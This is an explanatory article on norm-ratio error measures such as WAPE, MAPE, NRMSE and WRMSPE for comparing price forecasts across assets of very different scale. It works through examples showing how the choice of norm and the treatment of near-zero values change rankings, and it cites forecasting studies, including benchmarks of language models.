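# Relative absolute error measures for comparing forecasts of assets with very different prices

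## Why errors are divided by the size of the observed prices

A relative absolute error measure expresses the size of a forecaster's errors as a fraction of the size of the quantity forecast. Comparing forecasts of several financial assets requires a measure like this because their prices differ so much. One bitcoin has cost tens of thousands of dollars for years, a share in a large company often costs around a hundred, and some tokens (minor cryptocurrencies) cost a few cents. A one-dollar error is negligible for bitcoin, modest for the share, and many times the price of the token. A common method divides the size of each asset's forecast errors by the size of its observed prices, then averages these ratios over the assets. The result is a percentage and looks easy to read, but it depends heavily on how one measures "size" and how one averages.

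### Series, forecasts and norms

A series is a list of values at successive time steps, such as a share's closing price on each trading day. A forecast is a predicted value for a future time step. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call the last time step the forecaster has seen the forecast origin, and the period that follows it the horizon. The forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast value. If a share closes at 100, a forecast of 98 has an error of 2 and a forecast of 103 has an error of −3. The evaluation window is the run of time steps over which one scores the forecasts of a series.

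The simplest forecast of a price repeats the latest one. This is called the last-value, naive or random-walk forecast. If a share closed at 100 today, the last-value forecast is 100 for both tomorrow and next week. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a new random step that averages zero. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any method that beats the last-value forecast on such a series does so by luck, and they count stock prices among the series that come close to a random walk.

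Ranking forecasters over a four-day window requires combining each forecaster's four errors into one number. A norm is a single number that measures how large the values in a list are overall. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. For the list 3, −4, these norms are 7, 5 and 4, respectively.

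The norm ratio of an asset is the norm of its forecast errors divided by the same norm of its observed values over the same window:

norm ratio = ‖e‖ / ‖y‖

Here e is the list of errors and y is the list of observed values. The average norm ratio is the arithmetic mean of the norm ratios of several assets. With the L1 norm, the number of days cancels, so the ratio equals the mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the errors) divided by the average absolute price. This makes the L1 version the easiest to calculate by hand. The other two norms can give different scores for the same errors.

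### Two forecasters, three assets

In a four-day example, a large coin trades at 60,000, 61,000, 59,000 and 60,000 dollars, a share at 100, 102, 98 and 100, and a token at 0.10, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.10. Forecaster A's daily error is 600 dollars for the coin, 2 dollars for the share and one cent for the token. Forecaster B's errors are twice as large for the coin and half as large for the other two.

| | Large coin | Share | Token | Average |
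|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, daily miss | $600 | $2 | $0.01 | $200.67 |
| B, daily miss | $1,200 | $1 | $0.005 | $400.34 |
| A, L1 norm ratio | 1% | 2% | 10% | 4.33% |
| B, L1 norm ratio | 2% | 1% | 5% | 2.67% |

Measured in dollars, A's mean error is much lower than B's. The share and the token barely affect this result, because the coin accounts for 99.7% of A's total error and 99.9% of B's. Even if A predicted a price of zero for both the share and the token every day, its mean error would be about 233 dollars, still below B's 400. Squaring the errors makes the imbalance worse, with the coin accounting for more than 99.99% of each forecaster's total.

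The norm ratios reverse the order. A's errors on the coin add up to 2,400 dollars, which is 1% of the 240,000 dollars of observed prices. Its errors on the token add up to only four cents, but that is 10% of the forty cents of observed prices. B has the lower average ratio over the three assets.

Dividing errors by the observed price doesn't change how forecasters rank on a single asset, because all their errors are divided by the same price. The division matters only when averaging across assets. The average norm ratio is a weighted sum of dollar errors in which each asset's weight is inversely proportional to its price, so a one-dollar error on the token counts 600,000 times as much as a one-dollar error on the coin.

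The dollar average suits somebody who holds one coin, one share and one token, while the average ratio suits somebody who has put the same sum of money into each. The average ratio is usually better for judging forecasters, because the price of one unit is largely an arbitrary result of how many units the issuer created.

One asset can still dominate after division. The token accounts for 10 of the 13 percentage points in A's total, and without the token A and B tie at 1.5%.

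### Five series out of 1,001

Forecasting researchers ran into the same problem with real data. *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported a contest, now known as the M-competition, in which experts applied 24 forecasting methods to as many as 1,001 series. According to *M1 competition*, a web page of the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center (MOFC), one of its main conclusions was that the ranking of the methods varied with the accuracy measure.

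Armstrong and Collopy (1992) report in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* that Zellner (1986), in *A tale of forecasting 1001 series*, claimed the Bayesian method was the most accurate of the 24 in the competition because it had the lowest root mean square error (RMSE). RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so it keeps the units of the data. Armstrong and Collopy add that Chatfield reexamined the data two years after Zellner's paper and found that the RMSE ranking depended mostly on five of the 1,001 series.

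*Forecasting and loss functions*, another article from 1988, also concluded that good performance on mean squared error in the competition was due solely to the scale of a small number of the series. This does not make the Bayesian method a bad one, but it does mean that a claim about a thousand series rested on only a few of them.

Zellner's choice of measure was ordinary at the time. Armstrong and Collopy cite a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts in which practitioners picked RMSE more often than any other measure, and academics preferred it even more strongly. Preferences later shifted towards the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each absolute error by its own observed value and averages the results. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (Botchkarev, 2018) compares four such surveys. In 1982, 34% favoured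 squared-error measures and 15% favoured MAPE. The figures were 10% and 52% by 1995, and 9% and 44% in 2007. Because the surveys differed in their respondents and methods, Botchkarev treats the figures only as a trend.

Armstrong and Collopy tested how much it helps to control for scale, using 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the competition. They split each set into five subsamples, ranked 11 to 13 forecasting methods on every subsample, and checked whether the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. Under RMSE the average correlation was 0.20, and for forecasts eight quarters ahead it was −0.13, so the ranking on one subsample did not help predict the ranking on another. Under MAPE the average was 0.50. To rank methods as consistently as the steadiest measure in the study did with 18 series, MAPE needed 49 series and RMSE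 needed 170.

That is a large advantage, but for annual forecasts six years ahead the order reversed, with 0.54 for RMSE and 0.30 for MAPE. The data were also economic and demographic series, not asset prices.

Differences in scale still cause problems in current work. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates large language models on running estimates of sixteen US economic indicators. Five are counts, such as payroll jobs and home sales, and the rest are percentages or index values. In a plain sum of squared errors, the five counts make up more than 99.99% of the total. Existing home sales alone make up 45%, although the stock market reacts less to that release than to any of the others. Dividing each error by the indicator's typical size fixes this, but it inflates errors for indicators that stay close to zero. Prices are rarely that close to zero, so this seldom affects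 them.

Researchers still sometimes average raw errors. *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026) ranks 17 models of monthly farm prices by MAE, averaged over 64 test splits, 16 for each of four commodities. The commodity with the largest raw errors has the most influence on such a ranking. The study also computes MAPE and gives results for each commodity, so readers can check whether the ranking depends on a single commodity.

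### Properties of the ratio

The first property of the norm ratio, and the reason for the division, is that it is scale-free. Suppose someone requotes the coin in another currency at a fixed exchange rate c. Every observed price, forecast and error is then multiplied by c. Multiplying a list by a positive constant multiplies its norm by the same constant, so the ratio becomes (c‖e‖) / (c‖y‖), and c cancels. A ten-for-one share split leaves the ratio unchanged for the same reason. If each day's price is instead converted at that day's exchange rate, the multiplier changes from day to day and does not cancel.

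Adding a constant to both the prices and the forecasts also changes the ratio. If the share traded 900 dollars higher throughout and A still missed it by 2 dollars a day, A's ratio would fall from 2% to 0.2%. The ratio therefore makes sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero, such as price but not temperature in Celsius. Armstrong and Collopy state this condition for MAPE, and it also applies to the norm ratio.

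A forecast of zero at every step has a ratio of exactly 1 under any norm, because its error each day equals the observed price (the ratio is undefined if all the observed prices are zero). This gives 100% a clear meaning, but zero is a poor baseline for prices, since nobody expects Bitcoin to be worthless tomorrow. On the second to fourth days of the example, the last-value forecast, which requires no insight, has L1 norm ratios of 2.2% on the coin, 2.7% on the share and 13.3% on the token. Subtracting the ratio from one and calling the result "97% accuracy" only compares the forecast with a forecast of zero.

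The score can exceed 1. A forecaster who predicts three times the true price every day scores 2. Non-negative forecasts that are too low score at most 1, while the score for forecasts that are too high has no upper limit. Armstrong and Collopy describe the same asymmetry for MAPE.

The last property belongs to the L1 norm alone. Write eₜ for the error and yₜ for the observed price on day t. Then

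Σ|eₜ| / Σ|yₜ| = Σ wₜ · |eₜ| / |yₜ|, where wₜ = |yₜ| / Σ|yₜ|

On the right, |eₜ| / |yₜ| is the percentage error of one day, and wₜ is that day's share of the summed prices. Multiplying them cancels the day's own price and leaves |eₜ| divided by the summed prices. Adding these terms over all days gives the left side, the summed errors divided by the summed prices. The L1 norm ratio is therefore an average of daily percentage errors in which days with higher prices weigh more, as Kolassa and Schütz (2007) explained in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE*. MAPE averages the same percentage errors with equal weights.

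MAPE and the norm ratio nearly agree when an asset's price is stable. A's daily percentage errors on the token are 10, 9.09, 11.11 and 10, so the MAPE is 10.05% and the norm ratio is 10%. The two measures differ much more when the price crashes. Suppose a token trades at 1.00 for two days and at 0.10 for the next two, and a forecaster misses by 0.05 each day. The percentage errors are 5, 5, 50 and 50, so the MAPE is 27.5%. The norm ratio is 0.20 divided by 2.20, or about 9%, because the two days before the crash carry 91% of the weight.

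The scale problem between assets therefore also arises, to a lesser degree, within any single asset whose price moves a lot. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize researchers who seem not to understand that dividing a series by its mean does not fix the scale when the series has a strong trend. Kolassa and Schütz list advantages of the ratio, including that it works for series at or near zero, but these come from a different setting, demand for products that sell only occasionally.

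### One measure, several names

The L1 norm ratio has been reinvented or renamed so often that its names can cause confusion. Hewamalage and colleagues list it for a single series as the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), with the weights from the identity above. Kolassa and Schütz use the name MAD/Mean for the mean absolute deviation of the forecasts from the outcomes, divided by the mean outcome. For one series of positive prices, the two measures are identical.

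With several series, the names matter. A third name, normalised deviation, refers to the same fraction with both sums taken over every series in the dataset. Hewamalage and colleagues trace this usage to work by Salinas and others in 2020. The most expensive asset dominates this pooled ratio, just as it dominates the dollar average. In the three-asset example, the ratio is 1.0% for A and 2.0% for B, so A is ahead again.

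The term WAPE is used in both senses. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021), a study of a later contest in the M-competition series, defines WAPE for each series and takes the mean over series, which yields an average L1 norm ratio. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, instead cites WAPE as an example of a measure that aggregates errors in a scale-dependent way. When a WAPE covers several assets, the reader therefore has to check whether the division came before or after the assets were combined.

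"Relative absolute error" is worse, because it is also the established name of two measures that do not divide by prices at all:

- In Armstrong and Collopy, it is the absolute error divided by the absolute error of the random-walk forecast at the same horizon.
- In Jadon, Patil and Jadon (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Regression Based Loss Functions for Time Series Forecasting*, it is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of the observed values' absolute deviations from their own mean.

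The numbers are not remotely interchangeable. A's coin forecasts have an L1 norm ratio of 0.01. Under the definition in Jadon and colleagues they score 1.2, since the errors sum to 2,400 dollars and the deviations from the mean to only 2,000. (The same survey gives the possible range as 0 to 1, which this example already exceeds.)

### Current use

A recent example of the measure at work comes from Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PriceSeer*, who tested six large language models of 2025 on 110 US shares from eleven sectors. Each model received 249 days of price history and had to forecast the closing price 3, 5 and 10 trading days ahead. The score, under the name relative error, is

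η = |P_pred − P_real| / P_real × 100%

where P_pred is the forecast price and P_real the actual one. There is one target day per forecast, so the list of errors has a single entry, all three norms of it coincide, and η is a norm ratio under any of them. Averaging over shares then gives an average norm ratio.

The stated reason for the division is "eliminating the impact of price variance", which must mean differences in price level between shares. Dividing by price does not adjust for how much each price moves. For forecasts three days ahead, the six models still had relative errors between 0.6% and 1.6% in the consumer defensive sector (mostly makers of food and household goods) and between 3.7% and 4.3% in healthcare.

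Liang and colleagues also report the hit rate, the fraction of forecasts that get the direction of the price change right. The relative error does not measure direction. If a stock is at $100 and then closes at $99, forecasts of $101 and $97 both miss by $2 and have a relative error of 2.02%, though only the second predicted a fall.

Hit rate and relative error can rank the models differently. At ten days, DeepSeek-R1 had the best hit rate of the six models, 0.59, but also the worst relative error, 5.18%. The average hit rate across the models fell from 0.60 at three days to 0.53 and then 0.51 at the longer horizons, which is about what random guessing would achieve. The lowest relative errors at the three horizons were 2.14%, 2.53% and 4.30%. It is hard to tell whether these are good, because the main table compares the models only with one another and not with a last-value forecast.

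Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) did include a last-value forecast in *LEAF*, another benchmark from the same year. They used MAPE to score price forecasts for shares and for commodities such as gold and crude oil. The last-value forecast beat every other method they tried on market prices, and they concluded that forecasting exact prices is infeasible.

Cryptocurrency studies also rely on MAPE. *Quantifying Cryptocurrency Unpredictability* (2025) uses it to compare statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning models. It scores a chosen future time point by itself, so that nearer points, which are easier to predict, do not lower the reported error. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning, Hybrid, and Deep Learning Forecasting Models* (2023), which covers European markets and Bitcoin, reports MAPE alongside MAE and RMSE. Because MAPE has problems with values near zero, the paper also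 reports a measure that divides by the error of a standard statistical model.

None of these studies averages its ratios over shares, cryptocurrencies and commodities together, where the case for a scale-free measure would be strongest. The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) covers the widest range of assets. The benchmark it describes runs from equities and Treasuries to options, but divides errors by a simple forecast's error rather than by the observed prices.

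Language models also complicate the choice of evaluation window, because they sometimes answer with words, malformed numbers or too few values. *PRICE* (2026), a study of Bitcoin forecasting, computes every metric on the valid outputs only, while Tan and colleagues discard any model with more than 33% invalid outputs. When forecasters skip different days, their errors are divided by different denominators, so even for a single asset the ratios can rank them differently from their errors on a common set of days. A model whose invalid outputs fall on the most turbulent days will have a lower ratio because those days are excluded.

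## How the choice of norm changes the score

One large error can change the ranking of forecasters, even when no forecasts are missing, because the three norms weight large errors very differently. Suppose a share closes at 100 dollars on each of 100 days, and Forecaster C misses by 1 dollar on 99 of those days and by 40 dollars on the other.

Under L1, C's errors sum to 139 dollars and the prices to 10,000, so the norm ratio is 1.39%. The large miss makes up 29% of the total error. A dollar of error raises the ratio by the same amount on any day, so halving the large miss would lower it as much as eliminating 20 of the small ones.

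Under L2, the squared errors sum to 99 + 1,600 = 1,699, which has a square root of 41.2. The same calculation for the prices gives 1,000, so the ratio is 4.12%. One day accounts for 94% of the sum of squared errors. If C eliminated all 99 small misses, the score would fall only to 4.00%.

Under L-infinity, the ratio is 40 divided by 100, or 40%, and the other 99 days don't affect it. C could miss by 40 dollars every day and get the same score. Extending the window can raise the largest error but never lower it, so L-infinity scores from windows of different lengths are hard to compare. When the price moves, the largest error and the highest price can fall on different days, so the ratio may not match the percentage error on any day.

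### The same errors, a different winner

The choice of norm can change which forecaster scores better. For example, two forecasters predict a price that turns out to be 100 dollars on each of four days. One misses by 2 dollars every day, and the other is exactly right for three days and misses by 6 dollars on the fourth.

| Errors | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8/400 = 2% | 4/200 = 2% | 2/100 = 2% |
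| 0, 0, 0, 6 | 6/400 = 1.5% | 6/200 = 3% | 6/100 = 6% |

The steady forecaster scores 2% under every norm because its errors are all equal and the price is flat. The other forecaster wins under L1 and loses under the other two. Any single miss between 4 and 8 dollars, not just the 6-dollar miss here, gives opposite rankings under L1 and L2.

Real forecasts produce such reversals too. *PRICE*, the study of Bitcoin forecasting with language models, gives both the MAE and the mean squared error (MSE) of forecasts for the next eight hourly prices. The table below shows the square root of each MSE, so that both measures are in dollars. The first two rows are for OpenAI models that the study calls GPT-mini and GPT-nano, with a prompt that asks for an analysis before the forecast. The other two are for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B without extra training. In one, the model forecast all eight prices at once.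 In the other, it forecast one price at a time and used each forecast as input for the next.

| Model and method | MAE | RMSE | RMSE / MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-mini | $538 | $1,851 | 3.4 |
| GPT-nano | $958 | $1,498 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA, all at once | $2,064 | $2,721 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA, one at a time | $1,780 | $3,044 | 1.7 |

GPT-mini has a much lower MAE than GPT-nano but a higher RMSE. Just a few bad answers could cause this. Among 1,441 errors, a single miss of 60,000 dollars (roughly the whole price of a bitcoin at the time) adds 42 dollars to the MAE but 2.5 million to the MSE, which is more than the 1.2 million difference between the two models' MSEs.

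The LLaMA rows also change order when the norm changes. *PRICE* suggests that occasional extreme predictions may be the cause, and prefers the one-at-a-time method because of its lower MAE. A reader who cares more about large misses would choose the other method. This comparison is less clean, though, because the all-at-once method gave only 1,182 valid outputs against 1,441, so the two scores cover different hours. GPT-nano was missing only seven valid outputs.

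The norm can change the size of an improvement even when the ranking of methods stays the same. With LLaMA fine-tuned on Bitcoin prices, forecasting one price at a time gave a 17% lower MAE than forecasting all eight at once, but a 64% lower RMSE.

### High prices weigh more under L2

The norm also affects how much each day's price matters. The L1 norm ratio is an average of daily percentage errors with weights proportional to price. The L2 norm ratio has a similar identity, but for its square:

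Σeₜ² / Σyₜ² = Σ vₜ · (eₜ / yₜ)², where vₜ = yₜ² / Σyₜ²

The day's own squared price cancels in each term on the right, leaving eₜ² divided by the sum of the squared prices. The squared L2 ratio is therefore an average of squared percentage errors, weighted by squared price. A day with twice the price has twice the weight under L1 and four times the weight under L2.

For the token that crashed from 1.00 to 0.10, with a forecast error of 0.05 every day, the norm ratio is 9.1% under L1, 7.0% under L2 and 5% under L-infinity. The two days before the crash have 91% of the weight under L1 and 99% under L2.

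L2 penalizes misses more when they are large in dollars, but less when they are large only relative to a low price. For an asset that has lost most of its value, the second effect can outweigh the first, so L2 is not always the stricter norm.

### How far apart the two scores can be

For a given forecast, the L1 and L2 norm ratios differ by at most a factor of √n, where n is the number of time steps. The proof needs one fact about norms. For any list x of n values,

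‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖x‖₂

The left inequality holds because squaring the sum of the absolute values gives all the squares plus cross products, none of which is negative. The right one holds because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares (the difference is a variance).

Write R₁ and R₂ for the two norm ratios. To get an upper limit on R₂, replace its numerator by something at least as large and its denominator by something at least as small. For the lower limit, do the opposite:

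R₂ = ‖e‖₂ / ‖y‖₂ ≤ ‖e‖₁ / (‖y‖₁ / √n) = √n · R₁

R₂ = ‖e‖₂ / ‖y‖₂ ≥ (‖e‖₁ / √n) / ‖y‖₁ = R₁ / √n

A forecast that misses on only one day while the price is flat reaches the upper limit. In the four-day example the factor is √4 = 2, which is why 1.5% became 3%. Over 250 trading days it could be almost 16. By the same argument, the L-infinity score can be up to n times the L1 score, as when 1.5% became 6%.

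An exact relation is more useful in practice. Call the root mean square of a list divided by its mean absolute value the list's unevenness. It equals 1 if all the values have the same size and √n if only one of them is not zero. For forecast errors it is RMSE divided by MAE, the last column of the *PRICE* table. Then

R₂ / R₁ = unevenness of the errors / unevenness of the prices

Prices are usually quite even. If an asset's highest price in the window is no more than twice its lowest, the unevenness of its prices is at most 1.06, so R₂ can be at most about 6% below R₁. The unevenness of the errors has a larger effect on the gap between the two scores. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, their unevenness is about 1.25, and R₂ is about a quarter higher than R₁ when the price is nearly constant. A much larger gap suggests that a few large errors dominate.

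This also explains when two forecasters of the same asset rank differently under MAE and L2. The one with the lower MAE has the higher L2 error only if its errors are more uneven by a larger factor than its MAE is lower. GPT-nano's MAE was 1.8 times GPT-mini's, but GPT-mini's errors were 2.2 times as uneven as GPT-nano's, so GPT-mini had the higher L2 error.

### Mixing norms

The norm ratio uses the same norm above and below the line. Nothing prevents an analyst from dividing the L2 norm of the errors by the L1 norm of the prices, and the result is even scale-free. But it depends on the length of the window. If a price stays at 100 and the forecast misses by 10 every day, the L2 norm of the errors is 10√n and the L1 norm of the prices is 100n. The ratio is

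10√n / 100n = 10% / √n

An L2-over-L1 score is 10% for one day and 1% for 100 days, although the forecasts are equally bad. A token with a 25-day history would therefore score 2%, while a coin with the same daily percentage error and a 100-day history would score 1%. An L1-over-L2 score grows with the window instead and reaches 100% after 100 days.

Averages avoid this problem because they do not grow with the number of steps. The usual choice is the RMSE divided by the mean absolute value, one of several measures known as normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE). In the flat example, this ratio is 10% for any window. *PRICE* defines NRMSE this way and reports it alongside MAE, MSE, MAPE and a symmetric variant of MAPE.

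NRMSE equals the L2 norm ratio multiplied by the unevenness of the prices, so it is never lower than that ratio. For the crashing token, NRMSE is 9.1% and the L2 norm ratio is 7.0%. A forecast of zero scores exactly 1 on the L2 norm ratio, but its NRMSE on that token is 1.29.

One *PRICE* experiment shows how much the choice between NRMSE and MAPE can matter. An untrained LLaMA received the same Bitcoin prices either with full decimals or rounded to whole dollars. Rounding lowered MAPE by 29%, from 4.23% to 3.01%, and NRMSE by more than half, from 0.12 to 0.05. All 1,441 outputs were valid in both cases, so missing hours can't explain the difference. NRMSE fell proportionally more, most likely because rounding mainly prevented a small number of very large misses.

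In the final comparison with other forecasting models, the NRMSEs have only two decimal places, too few to be of much use. The adapted LLaMA has an NRMSE of 0.02 on the test set and its three closest rivals all have 0.03, so the gap before rounding could have been almost nothing or more than a factor of two. The other measures separate the rivals better but give different rankings. On the validation set, Chronos, a model built for time series, has a lower MSE than the transformer PatchTST but a higher MAPE. On the test set, Chronos has the higher MSE and the lower MAPE, at 1.77% against 1.78% for PatchTST.

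The name "NRMSE" is ambiguous in the same way as "WAPE". Hewamalage and colleagues use it for a version that pools all the series before dividing. For a single asset such as Bitcoin, pooling makes no difference.

### A measure that is not scale-free

The same survey lists a squared counterpart of WAPE, the weighted root mean squared percentage error (WRMSPE). In the journal version, Hewamalage and colleagues define it for a horizon of h steps as

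WRMSPE = √( (1/h) Σeₜ² / (1/h) Σ|yₜ| )

The measure depends on the currency unit because the root covers the whole fraction. Multiplying all prices and forecasts by c multiplies the numerator under the root by c² and the denominator by c, so the score grows by a factor of √c. If a share trades at 100 dollars and the forecasts miss by 2 dollars each day, the WRMSPE is √(4/100) = 0.2. In cents, the same forecasts score √(40,000/10,000) = 2.

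On a nearly flat price, WRMSPE is roughly the relative error times the square root of the price. High-priced assets can therefore still dominate the average, which the division is meant to prevent. In the three-asset example, forecaster A has a WRMSPE of 2.45 on the coin, 0.20 on the share and 0.03 on the token. The coin makes up 91% of the total, even though A's relative error is smallest there. A's average is 0.89 and B's is 1.67, so A ranks first, as it does in raw dollars, but B has the lower average norm ratio.

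The survey nevertheless lists WRMSPE among measures based on percentage errors, and Hewamalage and colleagues add in their preprint that it can be averaged over several series. A misplaced root sign is the most likely explanation. If the root covered only the numerator, as it does in the survey's formula for NRMSE, the measure would be scale-free.

The preprint's version of the formula omits the two factors of 1/h. Both versions give the same number because the factors cancel when one root covers the whole fraction. But correcting the preprint's formula by shortening the root to cover only the numerator, without restoring the factors, produces the L2-over-L1 mixture that shrinks as the window grows.

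### Squared and absolute errors in 918 experiments

A large comparison of neural networks offers some evidence on how often the norm changes a ranking. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) tested nine network designs on four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indices. Each network received 24 or 96 hours of prices and trading volumes and forecast the next 4 or 24 hourly closing prices.

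Saidd first tuned every design on one asset from each class, with five trials per horizon, for a total of 270 runs. He then fixed the settings and trained each design on all 12 assets, at both horizons and from three random starting points, which took another 648 runs. The test period was the last 15% of each asset's 30,000 hourly windows.

Saidd mainly used RMSE in the original price units, ranking the nine designs separately on each of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon and then averaging the ranks. Within each combination, all nine were scored against the same observed prices, so dividing by the L2 norm of those prices would not have changed the ranks. Averaging ranks instead of errors also kept Bitcoin from dominating the comparison. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, came first in 18 of the 24 combinations and had an average rank of 1.33, followed by PatchTST with 2.00.

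To check whether the results depend on the measure, Saidd also averaged RMSE and MAE within each asset class. For currencies and indices, the two measures put all nine designs in the same order. For cryptocurrencies, only the designs in sixth and seventh place swapped. N-HiTS had a slightly lower RMSE than TimesNet (352.91 against 352.92), but TimesNet's MAE was 2.5% lower.

The two norms agree closely because the ratio of RMSE to MAE, which reflects how uneven the errors are, varied little between designs. Excluding the LSTM, the oldest design, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.5 for every design in every class, and it varied even less among the five best designs in each class. Changing the norm could therefore reverse the order of two designs only if their scores were nearly tied. In *PRICE* the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.4, because language models sometimes give answers that are far off.

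The LSTM is the exception in the other direction, with an RMSE only 2% above its MAE for currencies and 5% above for indices. Its errors were therefore nearly all the same size, which suggests that its forecasts were stuck at the wrong price level, a problem that neither measure would show alone.

Saidd's evidence that the two measures agree is nevertheless weaker than it looks. He cites an R² above 0.99 between them, but R² measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and it can be that high even when the rankings differ, as the swap shows. The class averages are also in price units, so a few assets dominate them and the check reveals little about the cheaper ones. Bitcoin accounts for 93% of ModernTCN's total RMSE on the four cryptocurrencies, while the euro-dollar pair accounts for about half a percent of its total on the four currency pairs. The check also doesn't settle the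 closest comparisons. On Bitcoin at four hours, PatchTST beat ModernTCN by 731.05 to 731.63, and a lead of 0.08% could easily disappear under another norm.

Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and others, which similarly found that many different error measures agree on the most consistently dominant methods when the sample is large. They also warn that comparing methods by MAE is unfair when researchers train only their own method on absolute errors and its rivals on squared errors. Saidd avoided this by training all nine designs on squared errors.

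However, agreement between norms is not evidence of skill. Saidd's networks correctly predicted the direction of the next price change 50.08% of the time on average, and the comparison does not include a last-value forecast.

### Matching the norm to the cost

L2 suits a user whose costs grow faster than the size of the error. A fund that invests borrowed money can absorb several small losses, but one large loss may force it to sell everything. For such a fund, errors of 0, 0, 0 and 6 are worse than errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2. Saidd ranks by RMSE for this reason, arguing that large errors are disproportionately costly in financial risk assessment. Squaring is exactly right only if doubling the error quadruples the cost, and few users could say that about their own costs. L-infinity suits the narrower case of a fixed tolerance, where any error beyond a certain size is a failure and smaller ones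 don't matter.

L1 is the better choice if the loss from an error is proportional to its size, or if the largest errors are poor evidence of the forecaster's skill, as can happen when the data are bad. Suppose a forecaster predicts 98 for 100 days while the share trades at 100. The score is 2% under any norm. If a misplaced decimal point changes one of the observed prices to 1,000, the L1 score rises to 10%, the L2 score to 64% and the L-infinity score to 90%.

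The L1 norm reduces the effect of outliers but doesn't remove it. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend absolute errors over squared ones when the measure should be robust to outliers, but they still mark WAPE as unsuitable for series with outliers in their checklist, because an outlier can also distort the denominator. Correcting the data is better than relying on the norm.

Isolated jumps are a harder case, because they are real price movements. Suppose forecaster C's 40-dollar miss came from a takeover bid that nobody could have foreseen. Forecaster D also missed the jump by 40 dollars, and missed by 2 dollars on each of the other 99 days, while C missed by 1. D's score is 71% higher than C's under L1 but only 8% higher under L2, and they tie under L-infinity. If D had missed the jump by 36 dollars instead of 40, D would have beaten C under L2, despite being twice as far off on every other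 day. Under L2, luck on one day can therefore outweigh 99 days of better forecasts. But for somebody who needs to know how bad the worst days get, the jump is the most important day in the window.

Hewamalage and colleagues suggest developing measures that combine squared and absolute errors, like the Huber loss. The Huber loss squares errors up to a threshold and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. For assets with very different prices, that threshold would have to be a percentage. With a threshold of 5 dollars, almost every Bitcoin error would count as large and every error on a ten-cent token as small.

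## What happens when observed values are at or near zero

A percentage error can grow without limit as the observed price approaches zero. One near-zero price has little effect on the norm ratio, because the denominator includes all the prices in the window. If all of those prices are close to zero, the norm ratio has the same problem.

### One value near zero

Suppose a token trades at 10, 10, 0.01 and 10 dollars on four days, and a forecaster misses by 1 dollar each day. The percentage errors are 10%, 10%, 10,000% and 10%, so MAPE is about 2,508%. The L1 norm ratio is 4 divided by 30.01, or 13.3%. If the third day's price were also 10 dollars, both measures would be 10%.

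The norm ratio can be viewed as a weighted average of percentage errors, in which the third day's 10,000% error has a weight of only 0.033% and contributes 3.3 percentage points. If the price that day were exactly zero, MAPE would be undefined, but the norm ratio would still be 13.3%.

MAPE also stops being useful for ranking. A rival who misses by $3 on each of the three normal days and by $0.50 on day three has a MAPE of 1,273%, about half the first forecaster's, even though the rival's total error is more than twice as large. The rival's norm ratio is 31.7%, much worse than the first forecaster's.

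Real electricity prices cause the same problem. In *NSW-EPNews*, Bi, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of half-hourly wholesale prices in New South Wales, Australia, and kept MAPE as one of four measures. They excluded prices of exactly zero, but their reported MAPEs still range from 458% to 3,714% because prices of a few cents remain. Over the most recent tenth of their data, roughly 17,500 half-hours, missing a single one-cent price by 50 dollars adds 29 percentage points to MAPE.

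The ranking suffered as well. Of the three conventional methods in the study, ARIMA, a standard statistical model, had the lowest MAE on every subset of the data, while linear regression had the lowest MAPE. On the most recent half, ARIMA's MAE was 54.6 Australian dollars against 69.5 for linear regression, but its MAPE was 1,042% against 812%. The L1 norm ratio would have sided with MAE, as it always does on a single series. (The study also tested two language models, but several of their rows are identical to the last digit, probably through a copying mistake, so the conventional methods are the safer comparison.)

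### A whole window near zero

Some financial series stay close to zero. The most common are returns, the proportional changes in a price from one step to the next. A share that moves from 100 to 101 has a return of 1%, and most daily returns are no larger than a few percent in either direction.

A forecast of zero at every step scores exactly 1 on returns, as it does on prices, because each error equals the observed value. Forecasting a return of zero is the same as forecasting that the price will stay at its last value. In the three-asset example, this last-value forecast had norm ratios on prices ranging from 2.2% to 13.3%. On returns, it scores 100% for all three assets, as it would for any asset whose price moves at least once, regardless of volatility.

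A score of 100% on returns does not mean the forecast is terrible, and it is not comparable with a score of 2% on prices. Even real skill barely lowers the score. Suppose a share rises or falls by 1% every day, and a forecaster predicts moves of 0.1% and gets the direction right on 55 days out of 100. The error is 0.9 percentage points on those days and 1.1 on the others, so the norm ratio is 99%.

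The score can also become very large. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to hold its price at a fixed value, usually one dollar. If its daily returns alternate between 0.01% and −0.01%, a forecaster who predicts 0.1% every day has a norm ratio of 1,000%, even though no forecast is off by more than about 0.1% of the price.

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) compares four simple forecasting methods on three series. One series is the monthly log returns of the Walt Disney Corporation, which include negative values and exact zeros. (A log return is the change in the logarithm of the price, which for small moves is nearly the same as the return.) In this comparison, many of the standard accuracy measures were infinite or undefined.

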